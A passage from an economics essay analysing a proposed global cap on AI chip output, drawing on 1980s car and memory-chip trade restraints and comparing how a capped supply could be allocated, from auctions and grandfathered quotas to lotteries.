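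The average price of a Japanese car sold in the United States rose 25 percent, from $6,585 in 1980 to $8,229 in 1986, according to City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute. Inflation accounts for some of the increase, and so does a change in the cars. The economist Robert Feenstra found that Japanese companies switched to larger and more powerful models, which earned more per car under the quota. Nvidia similarly moved TSMC capacity from its H200 chips to its newer Vera Rubin chips in March 2026, after uncertainty over export rules stalled H200 sales to China.

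Levinsohn, Berry and Pakes (1999), in *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles*, tried to isolate the effect of Japan's car export limit. They used market shares and prices from 1971 to 1990 to estimate how buyers choose between car models, and used those estimates to calculate the markup each company would want to charge. They then tested whether Japanese companies priced their exports as if each car carried an extra cost. This "implicit tax" is the tax per car that would have raised prices as much as the export limit did.

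Their estimates are close to zero for 1981 to 1983 and about $400 for 1984 and 1985, which is still too small to distinguish from zero. They rise to $675 in 1986 and $1,558 in 1987, then fall to $1,063 by 1990. On these numbers, the limit took several years to have much effect, perhaps because high interest rates and a recession had depressed car sales when it began.

The later estimates are harder to interpret. Exports fell short of the limit from 1987 onward, by almost 600,000 cars in 1990, yet the implicit tax was highest in those years. Some companies may have used up their own quotas while others did not. The estimates may also include higher production costs that the model wrongly counts as scarcity. The yen nearly doubled against the dollar between 1985 and 1988, which made Japanese cars more expensive to produce in dollar terms. But Levinsohn and colleagues found that exchange rates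 had almost no effect on costs, a result they call "somewhat surprising". If exchange rates did affect costs, part of the implicit tax was not a rent.

The same model implies that the limit increased Japanese companies' profits. In *Structural Econometrics in Industrial Organization*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, Rysman (2009) writes that the restraint "implements the collusive outcome". *The Route to Japan's Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles*, a study of how the policy came about, also concludes that it gave windfall profits to the larger Japanese manufacturers. The size of such gains is uncertain even long afterward. Feenstra's estimate of the quota rents that went abroad in the mid-1980s ranges from $2.2 to $7.9 billion.

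Producers outside the limit gained as well. Levinsohn and colleagues estimated that American carmakers' profits rose by about $10 billion, with a standard error of about $7 billion, so the true gain could be close to nothing. Another study that Atsumi reviews found that European companies raised their US prices, which cost Americans $1.5 billion in 1982 and $3.4 billion in 1984. It estimated that higher Japanese prices cost $2.3 billion in 1982, a year for which Levinsohn and colleagues found practically no effect.

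Japanese carmakers got around their export quotas by building cars in the United States. Honda began in 1982, and nearly all the others followed within the decade. By 1993 they made more cars there than they exported from Japan. A worldwide cap on AI chips would aim to close this loophole by counting production wherever it took place.

### The semiconductor agreement of 1986

In the second case, which involved memory chips, governments came even closer to organizing a cartel. American chipmakers had accused Japanese companies of dumping, or selling below a fair price based on cost. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) describes the 1986 agreement that followed. The US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company every quarter, and Japan agreed to prevent exports below it.

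MITI pursued this by reducing supply. It issued forecasts that served as production targets, and in February 1987 it recommended a 10 percent cut in output. It had no legal power to enforce the cut, but it might delay export licenses for companies that ignored the cut. Many companies still evaded the guidelines at first. Chips left Japan through other Asian markets, and there were stories of smugglers driving them into the United States from Canada and Mexico, with room for about 25,000 in a car trunk.

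Compliance improved after April 1987, when President Reagan put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods because Japan had not kept to the agreement. Some MITI officials were reportedly pleased, since the tariffs showed companies that they should follow the ministry's directives. This is good evidence that a state can hold together a cartel whose members would otherwise cheat. Clyde Prestowitz, a US trade official at the time, later called the result "a government-led cartel".

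The price of a 256K DRAM chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, although memory chips normally become much cheaper over two years. Irwin attributes the rise mainly to a boom in computer sales, together with the production cuts, which had also discouraged investment in new capacity. Market analysts estimated that Japanese companies made $1.2 billion in 1988 on the next generation of DRAM alone. Baldwin (1994) explains in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that the price floor guaranteed above-normal profits to memory producers, and that Japanese companies held about 90 percent of the market.

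Because the boom and the cuts coincided, we can't tell from the DRAM price alone how much the agreement contributed. But the minimum prices also applied to EPROMs, erasable memory chips that keep their contents without power, and EPROM prices did not jump. American companies had stayed in that market, so Japanese producers controlled much less of the supply. Large producers outside a chip cap would limit the price rise in the same way. If China expanded production while other countries held to their quotas, the extra Chinese supply would restrain prices, and China would take much of the gain.

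High DRAM prices also sped up the entry of the South Korean companies Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. Sales at Micron, one of two American companies still selling DRAMs on the open market, grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. The American industry had asked for the agreement, but Irwin cites a rough estimate that foreign producers gained $835 million from it and American producers $260 million, while American buyers lost $1.2 billion.

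Prices of Japanese chips in the United States stayed well above the official minimum even after MITI eased its intervention in 1989. Irwin sees signs that the companies had learned from the restrictions how to limit output without an explicit agreement. If so, the effects of a chip cap could outlast the cap.

### Whether producers would lobby for a cap

Chipmakers might reply that their industry is growing and that a cap would deprive them of that growth. To include growth in the worked case, suppose buyers want twice as many units at every price, while the cap stays at the old level of output. The monopolist can then charge 80 for each of its 40 units, so its profit rises by half, from 1,600 to 2,400. Without the cap it would have made 80 units and earned 3,200, so the cap still reduces its profit by a quarter. Competing firms held at 80 units would also earn 3,200, compared with nothing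 if they had been free to expand.

The argument that chip producers would lose from a cap is strong for Nvidia, whose revenue doubled in a year and whose investors expect further growth. It is weaker for the memory makers, who have often lost money by expanding too much and might welcome a cap on HBM that stopped their rivals from doing the same. TSMC is in between. It has been reluctant to overbuild, but it is now investing heavily, including $165 billion in Arizona, and a cap could leave some of its new plants idle. Nvidia and Broadcom have both asked TSMC for more capacity, which suggests that each expected to profit from selling more. But each may have hoped to take sales from the other, so the requests don't prove that they would lose from a cap on everyone.

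No leading chipmaker appears to have taken a public position on an output cap. In the 1980s, Japanese carmakers and chipmakers resisted trade restrictions that later made them money. The car industry placed advertisements in American newspapers against import limits, and the chip industry felt that MITI, Japan's trade ministry, had abandoned it in the 1986 negotiations. The producers may not have foreseen the profits, or may have thought that the growth they were giving up was worth more.

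Once a limit exists, some companies have a reason to defend it. Ford and Chrysler wanted the car quotas to continue in 1985, while General Motors opposed an extension, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Costly Truth About Auto Import Quotas*. General Motors had just started building cars with Toyota, which may have affected its view. President Reagan stopped asking for the limit that March, but Japan kept it at a higher level. Atsumi attributes Japan's decision to fear of further trade disputes, so it isn't clear evidence that the companies wanted to protect their profits.

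Equipment suppliers would gain little from a cap. ASML sells machines to companies that are adding or upgrading capacity, and a lasting cap would remove much of that business without giving ASML any quota to profit from. Similarly, American equipment makers opposed the chip industry's complaint against Japan in 1985 because they depended on orders from expanding Japanese plants.

Buyers would probably resist a cap hardest. American computer companies took more than two years to organize against the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement, but after IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a lobbying group in 1989, they got the price floors removed in the 1991 renewal. The main buyers of AI chips are fewer and richer than those companies were, and they already lobby in Washington. Some are also producers. Google, for example, uses its TPUs in its own data centers, so it would weigh the value of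 any quota it received against the computing power it could no longer add.

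## Gains to companies that already hold chips

A company that owned AI chips on the day governments announced a cap would gain without making or buying anything, because old chips compete with new ones and a shortage raises the rent on both. Suppose a company owns one million chips, keeps them in use 80 percent of the time, and the rental price rises by one dollar an hour:

1,000,000 chips × 0.8 × 8,760 hours × $1 = $7.0 billion a year

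Running costs stay about the same, so nearly all of this is profit. If the chips have three years of use left and the discount rate is 10 percent, each chip is worth about $17,400 more, and the fleet is worth about $17.4 billion more.

A cap would also lengthen a chip's working life. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that a chip has almost no value once its power and cooling cost more than the market pays for its output. If rents on a given model fall 30 percent a year, a cap that doubled them would postpone that moment by about two years. However, keeping old chips in service would enlarge the installed stock and so limit the rent increase somewhat.

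People who say that a cap would "entrench incumbents" may mean that companies that already own chips would get a windfall on past purchases, that these companies would have a lasting advantage over new entrants, or that the ranking of the leading AI laboratories would change less often. The argument that owners would get a windfall is much stronger than the other two.

### Old chips in the shortage of 2026

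Technology companies typically depreciate AI chips over five or six years. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the largest of them of stretching these schedules, and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He expected old chips to lose their value sooner because Nvidia now releases a new design roughly every year. Princeton CITP was also skeptical, arguing that strong demand for old chips should be visible in rental prices, but wasn't in the prices available in December 2025.

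Rents then rose. The most widely quoted figures are Ornn's, published in October 2026 by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies. Two news reports differ on what they measure. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report, says rents had risen since January 1 by 143 percent for the H200, 54 percent for the H100 and 9 percent for the A100, which dates from 2020. Asianet Newsable says rents were 9 to 143 percent above a line that falls steadily over a six-year life, and also reports the increases since January given earlier (160 percent for the H200 and 35 percent for the H100). Because the line falls, rents should exceed it by more than they have risen since January. This is true of the H100 figures (54 and 35 percent) but not the H200 figures (143 and 160 percent), so the numbers can't all refer to the same dates and definitions.

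The falling line is also too easy a test. A chip that earned a constant rent for six years and then failed would lose value in roughly a straight line as its remaining years of earnings ran down. A six-year schedule is therefore consistent with steady rents, and steady rents would beat the falling line by more each year. Rents in 2026 also passed the harder test of at least holding steady, since even the A100 cost more to rent in October than in January. But H100 and B200 rents first fell about 23 percent below their January level, and a16z's *Charts of the Week* had noted an earlier fall in H100 and A100 rents during the spring and summer of 2025.

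Contracts and resale prices also suggest that older AI chips are holding or gaining value. CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's debut, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. In 2025 it re-rented a batch of H100s at 95 percent of their original price. Barkr's index of used-GPU prices, which compares each model only with itself over time, was 18 percent higher in March 2026 than in July 2024. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that even the H100 had gained value over the past year.

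Most of these sources have something to gain from the conclusion. Ornn sells price data, and CoreWeave and Meta own the chips in question. Part of the A100's value also comes from the limits of older data centers and would exist without a cap on chips. Tom's Hardware explains that older data center halls can power and cool about 20 kilowatts per rack, while Nvidia's current racks draw 120 to 140. The owner of such a hall can't install the newest racks without rebuilding it, so the hall has no better use than running A100s.

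The 2026 evidence probably understates how much a cap would raise the value of existing chips. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* argues that GPUs lose value more because better designs arrive than because they wear out. In 2026, old chips gained value even though better ones arrived in record numbers. Under a cap, fewer new chips would arrive to lower the value of old ones.

### Who owns the chips and who rents them

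Most of the windfall would go to a few companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These estimates are based on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and they exclude smuggled chips.

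If Google's chips were in use 80 percent of the time, an extra dollar per H100-equivalent hour would be worth about $35 billion a year to the company. Some of that gain would be delayed, because customers with fixed-price contracts keep paying the old rate until the contracts expire. CoreWeave said in August 2026 that only a very small share of its fleet was coming up for renewal.

The companies that develop the leading models are often not the ones that own the chips. The table gives median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

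| Laboratory | Computing used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rents nearly all |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google owns them |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rents nearly all |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta owns most |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX owns most |

The ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. It is much clearer which laboratories own their chips and which rent them. If OpenAI paid an extra dollar per hour for each of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents, its yearly bill would rise by about $15 billion, compared with the roughly $50 billion it committed to spend on computing in 2026. A cap would therefore hurt two of the leading laboratories and enrich the companies they rent from, some of which compete with them.

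### Whether owners would have a lasting advantage

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs more and so pushes up the market price. A standard example is an industry-wide wage agreement, which costs labor-intensive firms more than mechanized ones. A cap on chips seems to fit the theory, since an entrant has to pay the new price for all its computing, while an established company bought much of its own at the old price.

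A company that uses its own chips gives up the rent it could have charged someone else. Suppose scarcity adds $2 to the computing cost of an AI service, the price of the service also rises by $2, and an established company owns 80 percent of the chips it needs. Its spending rises by only $0.40, so its profit margin grows by $1.60. The company could have collected the same $1.60 in extra rent by closing the service and renting out its chips. It is richer, but once the forgone rent is counted, scarcity hasn't given it a cost advantage over a rival that rents all its chips. Owners do seem to consider what their chips could earn elsewhere. *Zuckerberg* (Dina, 2026) reports that Meta was exploring the sale of its computing power to outsiders.

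The advantage of having bought chips at the old price also fades as they wear out. If chips last five years, an owner that maintains its fleet will have replaced all of it at the higher prices under the cap within five years of the cap taking effect, unless it receives free quota. Someone who buys a used chip after the cap is announced gets no windfall, because the seller's price already includes it. That buyer would still lose money if governments lifted the cap, and so would have a reason to defend it.

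Companies that already hold chips could also keep their advantage longer for other reasons. Lenders are wary of new companies, so an established one with billions in scarcity rents could finance projects that an equally capable entrant could not. Large training runs need thousands of chips connected in one place, which an entrant may be unable to assemble from small lots at any price. A chip owner could also refuse to rent to competitors. Without a cap, a refused competitor can wait for someone to build another data center, but a cap would limit that option.

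A chip owner that refuses to rent to a competitor gives up income, however, and in 2026 owners usually chose the income. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The owner was xAI, a competing model developer that is now part of SpaceX. Google also rents chips to Anthropic. These deals are decent evidence that owners would rather collect rent than exclude rivals who could get chips elsewhere. Under a tight cap, exclusion would harm a rival more, but the rival would also offer more to avoid it.

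Owners might instead raise rents for everyone by leaving chips idle. Ignoring running costs, an owner with a share *s* of the market gains from idling a few chips only if the elasticity of demand is below *s*. Google has a quarter of the world's computing power, so it would gain only if the elasticity were below 0.25, which would mean very inelastic demand. The five largest owners acting together would need an elasticity below 0.71, which is plausible. This is a reason to watch for collusion under a cap, particularly since outsiders could not freely add chips in response.

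### Turnover among the leading laboratories

Anthropic owned very little hardware, yet by December 2025 it was using about two thirds as much computing power as OpenAI. Rapid growth in the world's stock of AI chips made such a rise easier. If the stock triples in a year, a laboratory with 2 percent of it can reach 10 percent by getting 14 percent of the new chips, and no other user has to give any up. If the stock is frozen, the laboratory must take chips from other users. If contracts on a fifth of the frozen stock expire that year, it must win 40 percent of those chips.

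A freeze would slow the leaders as well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI's use was growing about fourfold a year. If both companies grew at that rate from 20 percent of a frozen stock, they would need all of it within about 14 months. They could grow for a while by outbidding others, since the five richest developers probably used less than half of the total. Users with the least money, such as university groups and small companies, would drop out first.

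A cap would probably make it harder for an unknown laboratory to join the leaders, but it could also change the ranking among them in favor of laboratories whose parent companies own chips. Even that advantage is uncertain, because SpaceX owned most of its chips, yet its laboratory was probably fifth in computing power and SpaceX ended up renting computing capacity to a more successful competitor.

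### Buying before the cap takes effect

The prospect of a windfall gives everyone a reason to buy early, and US export controls have already set off rushes to buy. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips because they feared tighter rules. About $1 billion was for roughly 100,000 A800s due that year, and the rest was for delivery in 2024. The United States banned the export of A800s to China in October 2023, before most of the order could ship. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were also stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) ahead of expected restrictions, and that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. The United States restricted HBM exports that December.

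These buyers could draw on chips that would otherwise have gone to other countries, but before a global cap, buyers everywhere would compete for the same output. If factories were already full, as in 2026, the rush to buy would mainly determine who held the chips when the cap began, and the richest companies would probably outbid the others. They could also reserve computing power without buying chips. SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to come online until August or September 2026.

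Storing chips in a warehouse would rarely be profitable. A $30,000 chip held for a year costs $33,000 including 10 percent interest. If prices fell 30 percent a year without a cap, a new chip with the same computing power would cost only $21,000, so the cap would have to raise prices 57 percent above that level for the hoarder to break even. Buyers would do better to install the chips at once and earn rent, but that requires electricity. In August 2026, CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts of power but only 1.5 gigawatts running. Governments could discourage a rush to buy chips before the cap by giving no credit for chips bought after a past date, though a leak of the plan would start the rush earlier.

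### Remedies and what they would cost

Governments could count existing chips toward each company's allocation. If every large developer were entitled to 1.2 million chips in total, one that already had a million could buy only 200,000 more, while an entrant could buy the full amount. Companies would still keep the windfall on the chips they already had. The rule would also require a register of chips. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by two leaders of MIRI, would create something close to one. Owners would have to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a monitored facility, though it could remain privately owned. According to the treaty's notes, authorities could locate the largest data centers in days or weeks, but clusters of fewer than 100 chips might be very hard to find. Counting chips toward allocations would give companies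 a new reason to hide them or move them to affiliates. Regulators would also have to decide whether a chip that Microsoft owns and OpenAI uses counts toward Microsoft's allocation or OpenAI's.

A compulsory buy-back could remove the windfall if the government paid what the chips were worth before the cap was announced. If the million chips in the first example were worth $20,000 each then, the government would pay $20 billion. At the new price it would pay $37.4 billion, and the owners would receive their gain in cash from taxpayers. The US Constitution requires just compensation, which normally means market value, so owners would go to court over whether that value included the effect of the cap. The government would then have to run the chips or rent them out, often in buildings that still belonged to the former owners.

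Access rules would require large owners to rent chips to outsiders, including competitors, on the same terms they give their own laboratories. This would address refusals to rent but not the high price. If regulators also held rents below the market level, customers would want more chips than were available, and those who got them could profit by subletting. Owners would have less reason to maintain old machines, and inspectors would have more users to monitor.

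Set-asides would reserve some of the capped output for entrants and researchers. In the earlier example of a 6-million-chip cap, reserving 5 percent at the cost price of $30,000 would let recipients buy 300,000 chips a year at $20,000 below the market price of $50,000, a subsidy of $6 billion a year. If none of them would have bought at $50,000, the price to everyone else would rise by about $1,500. A university could make $20,000 on each chip by selling it, so the program would need a ban on resale and someone to enforce it. Large companies would also have a reason to set up or buy "entrants" to get their chips. The government could instead offer computing time on a shared public cluster, which would be harder to resell than chips, but it would then have to choose which projects got the time.

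## Ways of allocating a capped supply

A law that caps chip output must also determine who gets the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose national quotas and export rules that would limit each buyer's purchases, but they give no formula for dividing the quotas among chipmakers or for setting the buyers' limits. The usual methods of allocation are auctions, grandfathering (free quotas based on past output or purchases), queues, lotteries and price ceilings.

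To compare the methods, suppose that 300 companies each want one chip. The company that values a chip most would pay up to $90,000, the next $89,800, and so on in steps of $200 down to $30,200. A chip costs $30,000 to supply, so without a cap competing makers would sell to all 300 at that price. Suppose a cap limits output to 100 chips. Even if those go to the 100 companies that value them most, the other 200 together lose $4.0 million in value above cost because of the cap. The methods differ in how much they add to this loss and in who gets the scarcity rent.

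| Method | Who gets the chips | Who gets the rent | Added waste | Evasion it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction of quotas | The 100 highest bidders | Government, $4.0 million | Almost none | Agreements among bidders not to compete |
| Grandfathering, quotas tradable | The same 100 companies | Past buyers, $4.0 million | Little, unless companies spend money to win quota | Inflated purchase records |
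| Queue at $30,000 | Whoever waits longest | Nobody | $4.0 million | Duplicate orders, paid places in line |
| Lottery at $30,000, no resale | A random third of the 300 | Winners | $2.0 million | Multiple entries, secret resale |
| Price ceiling of $50,000 | Depends on how sellers choose | Sellers, $2.0 million; the rest goes to queuers, resellers or favored buyers | $1.0 million if sellers choose at random, $2.0 million if buyers queue | Side payments, resale above the ceiling |

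### Auctions and free quotas

In the simplest auction, the government sells 100 quotas, each a right to receive one chip, and every winner pays the highest losing bid. A company that wants only one chip has no reason to bid less than a quota is worth to it, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. If makers keep selling chips at their cost of $30,000, the 101st company, which values a chip at $70,000, bids $40,000 for a quota. Each winner pays that amount, and the government collects $4.0 million. A maker with market power would raise its price and leave less for the government.

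Under grandfathering, past buyers receive the quotas for free. If companies can trade quotas, chips sell for the same price as in the auction, and the only difference is who receives the rent. Suppose a company that values a chip at $50,000 receives a free quota. It would gain $20,000 by using the quota, since the chip itself costs $30,000, but $40,000 by selling it. The company therefore sells, and the chips go to the same 100 companies as in the auction, at the same total price of $70,000. Hahn and Stavins, in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property, meaning that under certain conditions the final distribution of tradable rights doesn't depend on who received them first.

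From 2005, the EU gave power companies most of their carbon permits free. The companies still added the permits' market value to the price of electricity, because burning coal used up permits they could have sold. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006) estimated in *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* that German and Dutch companies passed on between 60 and 100 percent of that value. In 2008, the consultancy Point Carbon forecast for the environmental group WWF that power companies in five countries would make windfall profits of 23 to 71 billion euros over 2008 to 2012. Permit prices later fell below the range it had assumed, so the actual gains were probably smaller. Since 2013, most power companies have had to buy their permits at auction.

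The carbon market operated under a lasting legal limit, as the chip market would under a cap, so it is good evidence that free quotas would not protect cloud companies' customers from higher prices. A cloud company that received its quota for free would still charge as much as the shortage allowed.

Grandfathering also affects behavior before the cap starts. *Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) studies this problem for firms that expect a future market in rights to carbon, water or fish. In the chip example, suppose the government grants one quota for every three chips a company bought in a base year. An extra chip bought that year then earns the company a third of a quota, worth about $13,300 for each year the cap lasts, so the company would pay $30,000 for a chip that was worth only $17,000 to it. Using a past base year prevents this but leaves companies that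 have grown since then with too little quota.

### Market power in quota trading

The independence property fails if one company is large enough to move the quota price. Hahn (1984) modeled this case in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*. As Chavez and Stranlund (2003) summarize his result, trading puts the rights to their best use only if the large company initially receives exactly as many as it would choose to hold.

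Suppose every second would-be buyer on the example's list is a division of one large company, and the other 150 are independent. In a competitive market, the large company would hold 50 quotas and the price would be $40,000. If it starts with none, each quota it buys raises the price of all the others it buys, so it profits most by stopping at about 33, which holds the price down to about $33,300. If it starts with all 100, it sells only about 33, which keeps the price up at about $46,700. The company has a reason to distort the price unless it starts with exactly 50.

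The loss from putting chips to less valuable uses is about $110,000 in either case, compared with $2.0 million under the lottery. But this calculation leaves out the company's other business. A large AI developer that competes with the buyers of its spare quota might hold back more of it to keep them short of computing power. Because five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, a regulator could not assume that quota trading would be competitive.

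### Queues and price ceilings

When sellers serve buyers in order of arrival at $30,000, buyers compete by waiting. If each day of delay costs every company $1,000, the wait lengthens to 40 days, at which point 200 companies have given up. The 100 that stay value the chips most, but each has lost $40,000 by waiting. That loss benefits no one, whereas in an auction each would have paid the same amount to the government, which could have spent it. If delay costs some companies less than others, chips also go to companies that value them less, since those with urgent uses drop out first.

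A price ceiling sets a legal maximum price but doesn't determine who gets the goods. At a ceiling of $50,000, 200 companies still want one of the 100 chips. Sellers collect $20,000 above cost on each chip, and the other $20,000 of rent per chip is available to anyone who can get one. If buyers queue, the time they spend waiting uses up that rent. If they can resell, a reseller keeps it and the final user still pays $70,000. Sellers who choose their customers may recover it in other ways, such as making the buyer take a less popular product or sign a longer contract. The ceiling does lower the price for buyers who get chips without queuing, going through a reseller or accepting such terms, but it doesn't end the shortage that created the rent.

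### Lotteries, and the evidence from Beijing and Shanghai

A lottery spares buyers from waiting in line, but it assigns chips regardless of what they are worth to the entrants. The average winner in the example values a chip at $60,100, compared with $80,100 in the auction, which accounts for the $2.0 million loss on 100 chips. Allowing resale would recover most of that loss, but it would also give each winner a prize worth $40,000, so people with no use for a chip would enter.

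Beijing and Shanghai both cap new car licenses, but Beijing allocates them by lottery and Shanghai by auction. Beijing's lottery, which began in January 2011, is free, and winners may not transfer their licenses. In Shanghai's monthly auctions, the average bid passed 92,000 yuan in March 2013, more than the price of many small cars. *Better Lucky Than Rich?* (Li, 2018) estimates that Beijing's lottery caused a loss to society of 30 billion yuan, nearly $5 billion, in 2012. A uniform-price auction would have raised nearly 20 billion yuan for the city, more than it spent on public transit subsidies.

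Nobody in Beijing had to bid for a license, so Li had to infer what licenses were worth. The method, described in a draft of the study (Li 2014), is to estimate demand from car sales and household surveys in Beijing, Shanghai and two nearby cities that had no caps at the time, and then calculate what each kind of household would have paid for the right to buy a car. The results therefore depend on the demand model. The draft's estimate of the loss was 36 billion yuan, a fifth higher than the published one.

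The draft also divides the loss into two parts. Giving licenses to people who valued them less than others did cost nearly 43 billion yuan, but the lottery avoided about 7 billion yuan in congestion and pollution costs, because the people who would pay most for a license tend to drive more and buy cars that use more fuel. An auction thus favors the users who do the most harm. In Beijing this effect was far too small to justify the lottery. For AI chips it could be larger, since the highest bidders may well be the developers whose training runs the cap is meant to slow. In the chip example, the auction would do worse than the lottery if each extra $1,000 a company was willing to pay came with more than $1,000 of extra expected harm. Nobody knows whether it does. A direct limit on training, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would deal with those developers better than a lottery, which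 would still give them chips a third of the time in this example.

The odds of winning Beijing's lottery fell from one in ten in January 2011 to one in a hundred by the end of 2013. Many entrants didn't need a car yet. *The Dynamic Efficiency in Resource Allocation* finds that households entered at least four years earlier, on average, than they would have without the cap. Companies in a chip lottery would have the same reason to enter every draw, and could also enter through subsidiaries.

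People resold Beijing plates despite the ban. Black-market prices reached 200,000 yuan, almost twice the price of a Ford Focus, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing licence plates fetch twice the price of the car*. Li assumed in the draft that such transfers were rare. If they were common, some plates reached people who valued them more, and the true loss from misallocation was smaller than Li estimated. Guangzhou, Tianjin, Hangzhou and Shenzhen later compromised by allocating some plates by auction and some by lottery, according to VoxChina.

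The US Federal Communications Commission at first assigned radio spectrum by administrative decision and later by lottery, but long delays made both methods unpopular. It then turned to auctions. The first, in 1994, raised ten times what the Congressional Budget Office had predicted, according to Li's draft, so the officials who had been giving spectrum away evidently had little idea of its value.

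### Competing for quota

Companies will spend money to win a quota that is worth $40,000. Economists call this rent-seeking. In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, Krueger (1974) analyzed it for import licenses, which many developing countries then rationed. The form it took depended on the allocation rule:

- Where governments gave licenses in proportion to factory capacity, companies built more capacity even while their existing plants stood partly idle.
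- Where importers received licenses in proportion to their applications, too many small firms entered the business.
- Where officials decided case by case, companies paid for trips to the capital, hired officials' relatives, or offered bribes.

Krueger argues that a bribe is more than a transfer from a company to an official, because people then compete for the official's job, for instance by getting degrees they would not otherwise need.

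In her model, workers leave farming to seek import licenses until the average income from importing and license-seeking has fallen to the farm wage. The total rent then equals the farm wage times the number of people seeking licenses, which is roughly what they would have produced on the farms. Rent-seeking therefore uses up resources worth as much as the whole rent, on top of the ordinary loss from importing less. In the chip example, rent-seeking would cost up to $4.0 million, in addition to the $4.0 million that the cap itself costs.

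Krueger put the rents from government restrictions in India at 7.3 percent of national income in 1964, most of them from import licenses. For Turkey in 1968, she estimated that import licenses alone were worth about 15 percent of national output. These figures measure the value of the rents. They equal the resources wasted only if competition for the licenses used up their full value, which she inferred from the size of the rents and did not measure.

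In her model, a restriction also does more damage when demand is inelastic, because the rent is larger and attracts more rent-seeking. Economists usually expect less damage in that case, since buyers hardly reduce their purchases as the price rises. If demand for AI chips turned out to be inelastic, the choice of allocation method would matter more.

Allocating quotas by production capacity would be especially unwise for chips. A chipmaker would build plants it was not allowed to run in order to claim a larger quota, and those idle plants could produce chips quickly if the agreement collapsed or inspections became lax. Allocating chips by data center capacity would similarly reward companies for building data centers they could not fill. An auction avoids this because companies compete by paying the government, though they may still lobby over the rules and how the government spends the money.

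### Fixing the quantity or the price

Governments could restrict chips with a tax instead of a cap. In the example, a tax of $40,000 per chip would also raise the price to $70,000 and reduce sales to 100. The two policies have different effects if demand differs from the forecast. If every company valued a chip at $20,000 more than expected, the price would rise to $90,000 under the cap with sales still at 100, while under the tax the price would stay at $70,000 and sales would double to 200.

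Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed which mistake is worse. Let *c* be the rate at which each further reduction in output becomes more costly, *b* the rate at which each further reduction becomes less beneficial, and σ² the variance of the unforeseen shift in costs. If both rates are constant, the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is:

Δ = σ² × (c − b) / 2c²

In the example, *c* is $200 because each further chip removed costs buyers $200 more than the last. Suppose demand is equally likely to be $20,000 above or below the forecast. If every chip does the same harm, *b* is zero and the tax is better by $1.0 million. If each additional chip does $400 more harm than the one before, *b* is $400 and the cap is better by $1.0 million. A cap is therefore the better choice when the harm from each additional chip rises steeply with the number of chips.

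Supporters of a chip cap generally think that, beyond some amount of computing power, a developer could train an AI system that nobody can control. This danger depends on the total stock of installed chips, and one year's output is only part of that stock. If a tax let through too many chips this year, governments could raise it next year. This weakens the case for an exact annual cap, but not for a firm limit on the stock.

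A hybrid combines a cap with a price floor and a price ceiling. If demand is weak and the price falls to the floor, the government stops selling quotas, so buyers get fewer chips than the cap allows. If the price reaches the ceiling, the government sells extra quotas to anyone who will pay that price, so the price can't go higher. Unlike the legal maximum price discussed earlier, which causes a shortage because the quantity stays fixed, this ceiling prevents a shortage by allowing more chips. If the government in the example sets the ceiling at $80,000 and demand is again $20,000 higher than expected, companies buy 150 chips instead of 100.

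Allowing a few extra tons of carbon in an expensive year may be reasonable, because each additional ton does about the same harm. Allowing extra chips defeats the purpose of a cap meant as a hard safety limit, because output exceeds the limit precisely when demand for computing is strongest, and from then on the policy is a tax. The government could instead issue 90 quotas at first and hold 10 in reserve for sale at $80,000. The total would stay at 100, but once the reserve was gone, the price would rise past the ceiling. No design can guarantee both a maximum price and a maximum quantity without leaving some buyers unserved. A price floor doesn't create this conflict, since it can only reduce the number of chips.

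### How sellers ration chips now

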